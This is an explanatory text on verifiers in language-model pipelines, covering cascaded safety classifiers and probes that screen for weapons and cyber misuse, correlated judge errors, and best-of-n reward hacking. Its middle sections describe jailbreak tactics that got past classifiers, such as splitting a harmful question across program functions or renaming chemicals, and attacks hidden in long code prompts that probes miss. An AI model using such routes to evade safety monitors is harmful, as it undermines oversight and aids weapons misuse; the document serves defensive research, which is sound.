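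Real workloads also include tasks that the generator can't solve. In 33 of the 60 HMMT problems, none of the 512 candidates was correct, and ADAP would keep searching on these problems until the money ran out. An operator therefore has to set a spending limit for each task, and will give up on some tasks that a longer search would have solved.

### Screening all traffic with a light classifier

ADAP releases an answer only after it passes the expensive check. Checking every released answer this way is hard when a system screens live traffic that is almost entirely harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are learned verifiers that screen such traffic and block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including when the user tries a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Here the candidate is the model's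 answer, and accepting it means judging it harmless.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for weaknesses in an earlier system that classified the user's input and the model's output separately. Attackers got past it by splitting a harmful question across the functions of a program, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the output together with the input. It was harder to get past but used 50% more compute.

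A lighter classifier placed in front of the large one reduces the cost. It reads all traffic and passes about 10% on to the large classifier, which costs three times as much per exchange. If the light classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 on average, compared with 3 for running the large classifier on everything. The light classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, so passing on 5% of traffic instead of 10% would save only about 12%.

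The final version therefore replaced the light classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of hidden states that the guarded model has already produced. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. By the same arithmetic, the average compute is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, an eighth of the two-stage cascade's, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% of the compute for serving Claude Opus 4.

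To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack each system. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative compute | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
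| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Light classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade with the light classifier used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A factor of three came from a newer large classifier and software improvements, and the remaining factor of 1.8 came from the cascade itself.

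There were too few serious attacks to rank the last three systems. If the probe system were only as robust as the cascade with the light classifier, 198,000 attempts would uncover 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none almost half the time. The attackers also faced different questions and rewards in different rounds. The results still suggest that the cascades saved a lot of compute without an obvious loss of robustness. No one in the paid programme found a single method that got either cascade to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the programme did find such methods for the cascade with the light classifier, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

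Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% published for the original classifiers. The version of the earlier system in this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is much smaller.

A cascade can keep refusals low even if its first stage is inaccurate. If the light classifier refused everything it flagged, users would lose about 10% of their answers. A flag only leads to a second check, so Cunningham and colleagues could set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

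### Which verdict is final

In both of Anthropic's cascades, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so an attack that evades the first stage gets through. If a light first-stage classifier flags 95% of attacks and a large second-stage classifier catches 98% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%.

A cascade's errors depend on which of the cheap check's verdicts are final:

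| Design | If the cheap check accepts | If the cheap check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact filter before a learned verifier | The learned verifier ranks the candidate | Final |
| ADAP | The expensive check decides | The candidate stays in the pool |
| Light classifier before a large one | Final | The large classifier decides |

The first stage's rejections can safely be final if it never rejects good outputs, and its acceptances can be final if it never accepts bad ones. A learned classifier guarantees neither, so the designer has to choose which of its errors to leave uncorrected. Anthropic's design protects harmless users from the first stage's false alarms, but it doesn't catch attacks that the first stage misses.

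The final version evaluates flagged exchanges using a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the large classifier, instead of the classifier's score alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that this combination caught more attacks than either model alone. A pass from the probe is still final for the part of the answer scored so far, but the probe keeps scoring as the model generates text and can flag the exchange later.

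A cascade can also let its first check both accept and reject items when the score is clear enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe passes prompts that score below a low cut-off and flags those that score above a high one, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, the combination had a lower weighted error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually made the results worse, presumably because it overturned some of the probe's correct verdicts.

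The same experiments show that a first-stage check can fail badly on input unlike its training data. One probe, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. If the first stage of a cascade could pass inputs without sending them to the second, most of those long attacks would get through however good the second stage was, unless the lower cut-off was set to catch them. A probe with a different design, also trained on short prompts, missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones. A developer should therefore test the first stage separately on every kind of input it will receive.

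The cheaper check is sometimes the better one. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents. At a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large language model given the same text, caught 72.7%. Only the probe had specialised training, however, and the language models did better on short, isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed. If the probe is better on a given kind of traffic, sending its flags to Kimi K3 for a final decision could reduce the number of attacks caught.

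Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against the guarded model. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful goals in the test, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attackers had not seen the probe's verdicts, so people who could test their attacks against it would probably find more that evade it. A second stage that reviewed only flagged sessions would also miss the unflagged attacks.

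Even a tiny probe can delay answers if the system waits for its score before sending each piece of text. With 64 users at once and the probe running on one of the model's own processors, the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds and total output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own processor cut the output loss to 0.6% but required five processors instead of four.

### Setting the cut-offs and checking final verdicts

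In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when a system should accept a candidate, reject it or run the expensive check. They assume that the cheap score is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 70% of candidates with a score of 0.7 are correct. Suppose that running the expensive check counts as a loss of 1, releasing a wrong candidate as a loss of 10 and discarding a correct one as a loss of 4. For a candidate with score w, the expected loss is 10(1 − w) for accepting, 4w for rejecting and 1 for checking. The system should therefore accept above 0.9, reject below 0.25 and run the expensive check in between.

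A calibrated score saves checks only when it is close to 0 or 1. If half of all candidates are correct and every candidate scores 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated, but the system still has to check everything. A safety screen also needs an extreme upper cut-off. If one harmful answer does as much damage as a million checks cost, the screen should pass an answer without the expensive check only when its chance of harm is below one in a million. Measuring such a small probability reliably takes a very large amount of data.

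If a candidate is accepted or rejected without the expensive check, any error goes unnoticed, as it does when a filter rejects a candidate. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, therefore runs the expensive check on a small random share of the candidates it would otherwise accept or reject outright. It moves the cut-offs when these checks show too many wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. This keeps both error rates close to the operator's targets, even if the tasks change over time. Running fewer random checks reduces use of the expensive check but makes the error rates harder to control.

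The researchers tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles that a language model filled in one digit at a time. Checking every digit with the verifier solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, while the learned score alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, the learned scores were less decisive, so the algorithm skipped a smaller share of the checks. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, while checking every candidate reached 63.5% with 2.8.

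The targets apply to the average error rate over all tasks, so the rate on one type of task can be much higher. Kiyani and colleagues suggest letting the cut-offs depend on the task as well as the score, but leave this to future work.

Random checks would add little to the cost of a cascade like Anthropic's. If the large classifier also checked a random 1% of the exchanges that the light classifier lets through, the average cost would rise from 1.3 to about 1.33. However, random checks would find rare attacks very slowly. If one in 100,000 of the exchanges let through is an attack, the large classifier would randomly check about 9,000 of every million exchanges the cascade handles, and would most likely see no attacks among them. Replaying known attacks is a faster way to estimate what the light classifier misses, but only for methods that someone has already discovered.

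## Why repeated and stacked verifiers add less than expected

A developer who finds one learned verifier too unreliable can run it again, or add other verifiers, and release only the candidates that pass every check. Each check then acts as a *gate*, and the benefit of adding gates depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

### The calculation for independent gates

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct. The odds that a candidate is correct are then p/(1 − p). A gate with true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f multiplies these odds by t/f for each candidate it accepts. If the gates err independently, then

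odds after k gates = p/(1 − p) × (t/f)ᵏ

Aksu (2026) derives this rule in *Odds Law* and shows that whenever t is greater than f, failures shrink exponentially as gates are added, so each tenfold reduction takes the same number of extra gates.

Suppose that half of the candidates are correct and that each gate accepts every correct candidate and 30% of the wrong ones. Each gate then multiplies the odds that an accepted candidate is correct by 3.3. After one gate, 76.9% of the accepted candidates are correct. After ten, 99.9994% are correct, and about one in 170,000 is wrong.

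### Why later gates catch less

This calculation assumes that every wrong candidate has the same chance of passing. In practice, some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose that half of the wrong candidates contain an obvious slip, which the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle mistake, which it accepts 50% of the time. The first gate accepts 30% of the wrong candidates. Five in six of those have a subtle mistake, so the second gate accepts 43% of the wrong candidates that reach it. With each further gate, the acceptance rate moves closer to 50%.

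Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a formula by letting f vary from one wrong candidate to the next:

1. A wrong candidate with false-accept rate f passes k gates with probability fᵏ.
2. Averaged over all the generator's errors, this probability is E[fᵏ], which statisticians call the k-th moment of f.
3. If correct candidates always pass, the share of correct candidates among those that pass all k gates is p/(p + (1 − p)E[fᵏ]).

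Treating the gates as independent means using the k-th power of the average false-accept rate instead of the average of the k-th powers, E[fᵏ]. This gives the right answer for one gate, but with two or more it underestimates the share of errors that pass them all, unless all errors are equally hard to catch.

To get numbers, Han assumes that f follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The curve is determined by the average false-accept rate and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong candidate. The correlation is 0 if all errors are equally hard to catch, and 1 if the verifier always accepts some errors and never accepts the rest. The table uses an average false-accept rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.3 and equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates.

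| Gates | Errors reaching the last gate that it accepts | Accepted candidates that are correct | The same if gates were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

With ten gates, about one accepted candidate in 56 is wrong, roughly 3,000 times as many as if the gates were independent. The error rate falls as a power of the number of gates instead of exponentially. By Han's formula, it would take about 64 gates for 99.9% of accepted candidates to be correct, compared with six if the gates were independent.

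### Errors that no gate catches

Some errors may pass every time, for example because the verifier lacks the same fact as the generator. Han calls these a blind spot. If they make up a share c of all errors, E[fᵏ] can never fall below c, and the share of correct answers among accepted candidates can never exceed

p/(p + (1 − p)c)

If half the candidates are correct and the blind spot is 5%, the precision of the whole stack of gates can't exceed 1/1.05, or 95.2%. If the generator is right only one time in five, that ceiling falls to 83%. Generating more candidates can't raise it.

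Real verifiers also reject some correct candidates, so adding gates can make the result worse. In another of Han's examples, a gate accepts 67% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones on average, but few correct candidates pass almost every time. The share of correct answers among accepted candidates peaks at 78.7% after five gates and falls to 62% after twenty, when only about 1% of the correct candidates and 0.6% of the wrong ones remain. If the gates' errors were independent, almost all candidates that passed twenty gates would be correct.

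These results are theoretical, and Han has tested them only on synthetic data. In one simulation, Han fitted the model to eight verdicts per wrong candidate and predicted 95.4% reliability after five gates; the true figure was 95.3%. This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real verifiers meet them. The main assumption is that a candidate's verdicts are independent once its own false-accept rate is known, which suits repeated calls to one model better than a mix of different checks.

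### When a majority vote helps

A system can also accept a candidate when more than half of the verdicts are positive, which protects correct candidates from a single mistaken rejection. Voting over many calls removes random mistakes but reinforces consistent ones, because the result almost always matches the verdict the verifier gives that candidate most often.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single call, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k calls. Iyengar proves that voting raises the precision ceiling for a task only if

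Fₖ/F₁ < Tₖ/T₁

In other words, voting has to increase the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

Suppose that 40% of answers are correct. Among the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted each time the judge is called, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. If the judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers on every call and always rejects the other 10%, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting each correct answer on each call, the vote accepts nearly all of them, and that share rises from 46% to 53%.

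Both cases occurred when Iyengar tested votes with eight language models as judges, sending each call to one of them at random:

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Change in success with 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so further calls mostly repeated the same mistake. Voting lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of problems but hardly changed the average ceiling.

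On GPQA, the gain was largest with 64 candidates, at 4.8 points. A forecast that used the same judge error rates for every question predicted 10 points, because it ignored that the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. Always making nine judge calls also fell 3.8 points short of the best plan on GPQA and 1.7 points short on MATH-500 when each call cost as much as generating a candidate.

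### Nine judges with two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges from different developers make different mistakes, using nine language models from seven model families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

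Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of every two judges and converted the average, φ, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 effective votes, and five judges already supplied two. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

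The majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on.

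Changing the judges' instructions made little difference, and asking them to reason before answering raised the correlation slightly. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. On two other sentence tasks and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the panel provided 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes. The best single judge beat the panel on all three, though finding that judge requires labelled data.

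Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so part of the measured correlation may come from judges sharing a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because the panel still supplied only 2.7 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli tested only classification and preference tasks, with models that are no longer current, and notes that the correlation may differ for tasks such as code review.

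### Verifiers from other model families

Choosing judges from different families did little to reduce the correlation between judges in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families.

A verifier from another family can still be better at catching the generator's errors. Lu and colleagues found that such verifiers usually brought larger gains than self-checking. Kohli instead measured how often judges share errors with one another. A developer may therefore gain from choosing the first verifier from another family, even if a second or third outside verifier adds little.

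*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more readily models accept their own errors. Six models answered questions about medical images, then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The researchers corrected for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

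A model can be better at finding its own errors than another model's. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics solutions, GPT-5 was worse at finding errors in solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro than in its own. Using a different model as the verifier may also fail to help if that model is weaker and misses too many errors.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested mixed pairs of reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

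### Using different evidence

A verifier can repeat the generator's mistake even if it never sees the generator's answer. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the medical questions again from scratch, 79% of the wrong answers came back the same or in a compatible form.

A narrower test worked better. The researchers compared the original answer with a new one and, where they differed, identified the smallest visible feature of the image that would decide between them. The model then examined that feature in a new session without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule used its observation to keep or reverse the earlier acceptance. This reversed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

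*VeriHarness* (2026) explains in similar terms how a model can improve on its own output. When several attempts at a task disagree on specific points, the verifier can look up a source or redo a calculation to check one disputed claim. The generator had the same tools but might never have taken that step.

Running a program also provides evidence that reading it doesn't, so tests caught errors that Orlanski and colleagues' reward model had missed. But fixed rules can repeat the same mistake across candidates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors in training, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem. Part of this correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others.

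### Searching for errors and validating each one

A judge that reads a whole solution has to find an error and decide whether it matters. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate these tasks. Their system, OSVerify, is meant for mathematics where correct solutions are rare and experts review whatever the verifier passes. It aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most a set share of correct ones. It works in four steps:

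1. A model splits the solution into two parts and splits those again, unless a part is already simple enough.
2. The model searches the whole solution and each part for possible errors, always with the full text available.
3. A validator examines each proposed error 16 times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error received. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

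Nie and colleagues compared this with collecting 16 independent verdicts on the whole solution and rejecting it if enough of them were negative. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. All three methods used the model gpt-oss-120b.

| Solutions | Votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
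| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Increasing the number of votes on the whole solution from 16 to 64 did not raise the share of wrong solutions rejected, which fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. If a judge overlooks an error in most readings, more votes only give a more precise estimate of how often it does so.

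If any one of the 16 judges can reject a solution, the solution must pass all 16. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, this rule rejected more than 10% of the correct solutions with both models tested. OSVerify also rejects a solution for a single error, but only after checking that error repeatedly. Its weak point is the search, because the validator can only confirm errors that the search has proposed.

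OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, roughly half of them for validation, but it was still a better use of compute than voting. On Putnam100, with a budget of about 128,000 tokens per solution, it rejected 86% of wrong solutions at its best settings, compared with 41% for voting.

The test sets contain only 35 to 50 correct solutions each, so a 5% limit allows one or two wrongful rejections. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to report the main results. In a separate test, they set the thresholds using 100 other correct solutions. OSVerify then rejected 78% of the wrong Putnam solutions and 4% of the correct ones, while voting rejected no solutions.

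### Estimating correlation from two verdicts

A developer can measure how much a repeated verdict adds before building a stack of gates. Han's method starts with wrong candidates from the generator that the system will actually use, because errors from another source may be easier to catch. The verifier judges each of them twice, with enough randomness in its sampling that the two verdicts can differ. If m₁ is the share of all verdicts that are acceptances and m₂ is the share of candidates that the verifier accepts both times, then

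correlation = (m₂ − m₁²)/(m₁(1 − m₁))

Suppose the verifier checks each of 200 wrong candidates twice, accepting 30 both times, 60 once and 110 never. It accepts in 120 of 400 verdicts, so the acceptance rate m₁ is 0.3. The share of candidates accepted both times, m₂, is 30/200, or 0.15. The correlation between the two verdicts is therefore (0.15 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.29. If the verdicts were independent, the verifier would accept only about 18 candidates both times.

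The estimate is rough with a few hundred candidates. In Han's simulation, two verdicts on each of 4,000 candidates gave an estimate of 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. However, two verdicts per candidate are not enough to find the blind-spot ceiling. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the errors and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. With equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates, the first has a ceiling of 91% and the second has no ceiling below 100%. The two verifiers were hard to tell apart with five verdicts per candidate but not with 50.

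The most useful figure for choosing a second verifier is how often it accepts wrong candidates that the first has accepted. In the example, a repeated call accepts 50% of them (m₂/m₁), although its overall false-accept rate is 30%. An independent verifier that accepts 40% of wrong candidates would therefore be a better second gate, if it accepts correct candidates as often as the repeated call does.

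## How choosing the top score exploits a verifier's errors

A learned verifier's score combines a candidate's true quality with some error. A system that releases the highest-scoring of many candidates therefore tends to pick one that is overrated as well as good. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is badly overrated, so results can get worse even though the generator stays the same and nobody attacks the system. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and overpays.

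### Quality plus noise

Suppose that the candidates' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The verifier's score is this quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a candidate with a known score:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V/(V + E)

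Here V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. In the example both are 1, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. The winner's score overstates its quality, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so adding candidates always helps.

Suppose a second verifier makes the same errors on 99% of candidates, but on a random 1% its errors have a standard deviation of 10. Large errors are then much more common, which statisticians call a heavier tail.

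| Candidates | Winner's score, thin tail | Winner's quality, thin tail | Winner's score, heavier tail | Winner's quality, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 15 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 25 | 0.2 |

Among 1,000 candidates, about ten have the larger kind of error, and one of those ten gets the top score 96% of the time. That candidate's score of 15 comes almost entirely from error.

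An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish the two verifiers. Given two random candidates, the first verifier ranks the better one higher 75.0% of the time and the second 74.6%. If the chance of an error falls only as a power of its size, the error distribution's tail is even heavier. The winner's expected quality then falls back to that of a random candidate as the number of candidates grows, because a little extra quality barely changes the chance of an enormous score.

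Errors can also depend on the candidate's content. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model will rate extremely long answers highly, even though answers stop improving beyond some length. The researchers suspect that such failures, on outputs unlike the training data, cause most of the decline they measured.

### The share of correct candidates at the top

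For tasks with right and wrong answers, Iyengar proves that as n grows, the top-score rule's success rate approaches the share of candidates at the very top of the score range that are correct. The success rate of a random pick from the accepted candidates instead approaches the share of all accepted candidates that are correct, which is the precision ceiling.

If scores fall into bands, let R_b be the share of candidates in band b or below and q_b the share of candidates in band b that are correct. Then

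success = sum over all bands of (R_bⁿ − R_{b−1}ⁿ) × q_b

The bracket is the probability that the highest score in the batch falls in band b. Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time and the scores fall into three bands:

| Band | Share of candidates | Correct within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2% | 30% |
| Middle | 38% | 80% |
| Low | 60% | 15% |

The top-score rule succeeds 68% of the time with four candidates and peaks at 72% with seven. It then falls to 66% with 16 candidates, 44% with 64 and 30% with 256, because large batches nearly always contain a candidate from the top band, and only 30% of that band is correct. A random pick from the top two bands would approach 77.5%. If 95% of the top band were correct, the top-score rule would approach 95% and the random pick only 81%. Iyengar's results show that both situations occur, since each rule did better on one of the two benchmarks,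 MATH-500 and GPQA.

A developer can't tell which case applies from the verifier's overall accuracy. The top score band is also hard to measure because a small pilot contains few candidates from it. Combining scores from different tasks can also mislead. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that patches for easier issues got higher scores. A working patch scored above a broken one 79% of the time when the two could come from different issues, but only 75% of the time when they came from the same issue, and best-of-n compares patches for the same issue.

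### How far best-of-n moves the output

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it changes the distribution of outputs. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output by nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. The factor is n for the best-scoring output and close to zero for poor ones. Its average logarithm over the released outputs is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the generator:

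divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. The formula is exact if no two candidates tie, and an upper bound otherwise. For example, if the generator always writes the same answer, selection changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

The divergence limits how much average quality can change. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). This limit is 1.9σ for 16 candidates and 3.4σ for 1,000. By symmetry, the same limit applies to a fall in quality, and the divergence does not show whether quality will rise or fall. In the noise example, both verifiers produce the same divergence at 1,000 candidates, but one winner has a quality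 of 2.3 and the other 0.2.

Rare failures can also become common when the divergence is small. Suppose that 1% of outputs are harmful and the verifier scores them above everything else. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, calculate that best-of-n releases a harmful output 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. The divergence is only 3.6 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. Best-of-n can make any type of output up to n times as common, so the generator's own failure rate guarantees only that the pipeline's rate is at most n times as high.

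Gao and colleagues also warn against using divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same change in quality. Some changes to a model's output increase the divergence without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

### Measurements of the rise and fall

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall beyond about 400 candidates, but measuring the effect precisely would have required very many human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model, then used the small models to select answers and the gold model to score the selected answers.

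As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain over a single answer followed

gain = d × (α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is four times β, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2, or about 147 candidates, and returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million. Over-optimisation in best-of-n is slow under this formula because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using batches of up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula also predicted the results of a later run with up to 60,000.

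The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made it possible to predict the peak score. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, and its score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. The main limitation is that the gold model belongs to the same family as the models under test, and its scores can differ from what people want.

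Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. Each reward model's highest gain grew roughly with √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, growth with log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain. The trend also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

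Their theory explains why more data allows more candidates. The possible gain depends on the smaller of two quantities, the divergence and the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Increasing the divergence beyond what the data can support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. With n candidates, the divergence is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates worth generating should grow as a power of the number of comparisons, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. The theory doesn't specify the constants, so a developer can't calculate n from the size of a dataset.

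### Why best-of-n degrades in theory

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a better way of choosing answers. Let ε be the verifier's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs. A coefficient C measures how rare the desired answers are. If the goal is simply a correct answer and the generator is right with probability p, C is 1/p. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

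C/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows, because a large batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term covers the verifier's errors. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so the mean squared error on released outputs can reach nε², and the average error can be as large as ε√n.

The two terms are equal when n = (C/ε)^(2/3). With p = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this is about 22 candidates, and each term is 0.23. At 400 candidates the second term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, and most verifiers should do better. But Huang and colleagues prove that some tasks come close to this worst case, so any general guarantee for best-of-n must get worse as n grows.

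Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting, β, for how strongly to favour high scores:

1. Generate n candidates and score them.
2. Find the number λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over all candidates is 1. Each candidate's value in this average is its weight.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Release the first one accepted.

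When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β, which limits how much more likely a rare, overrated output can become, however many candidates the system generates. With the best β, the shortfall is at most about ε√C, or 0.11 in the example, again ignoring constants. The method needs no extra model, but it needs more candidates than best-of-n to reach its best guarantee, about 45 instead of 22 in the example. The best β also depends on ε and C, which developers rarely know.

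The pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-n varied with both the reward model and the questions. The experiments tested both methods on three sets of questions with four reward models, selecting from 8,192 candidates generated by Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method left it about unchanged (+0.9%). With the two largest reward models, both methods gained 12% to 13% on the same questions. On MATH, the two methods were almost level with the weakest reward model, but with the largest one the pessimistic method gained 26.7% and best-of-n 21.7%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. Its results also used the best β for each comparison, while best-of-n always selected from all 8,192 candidates.

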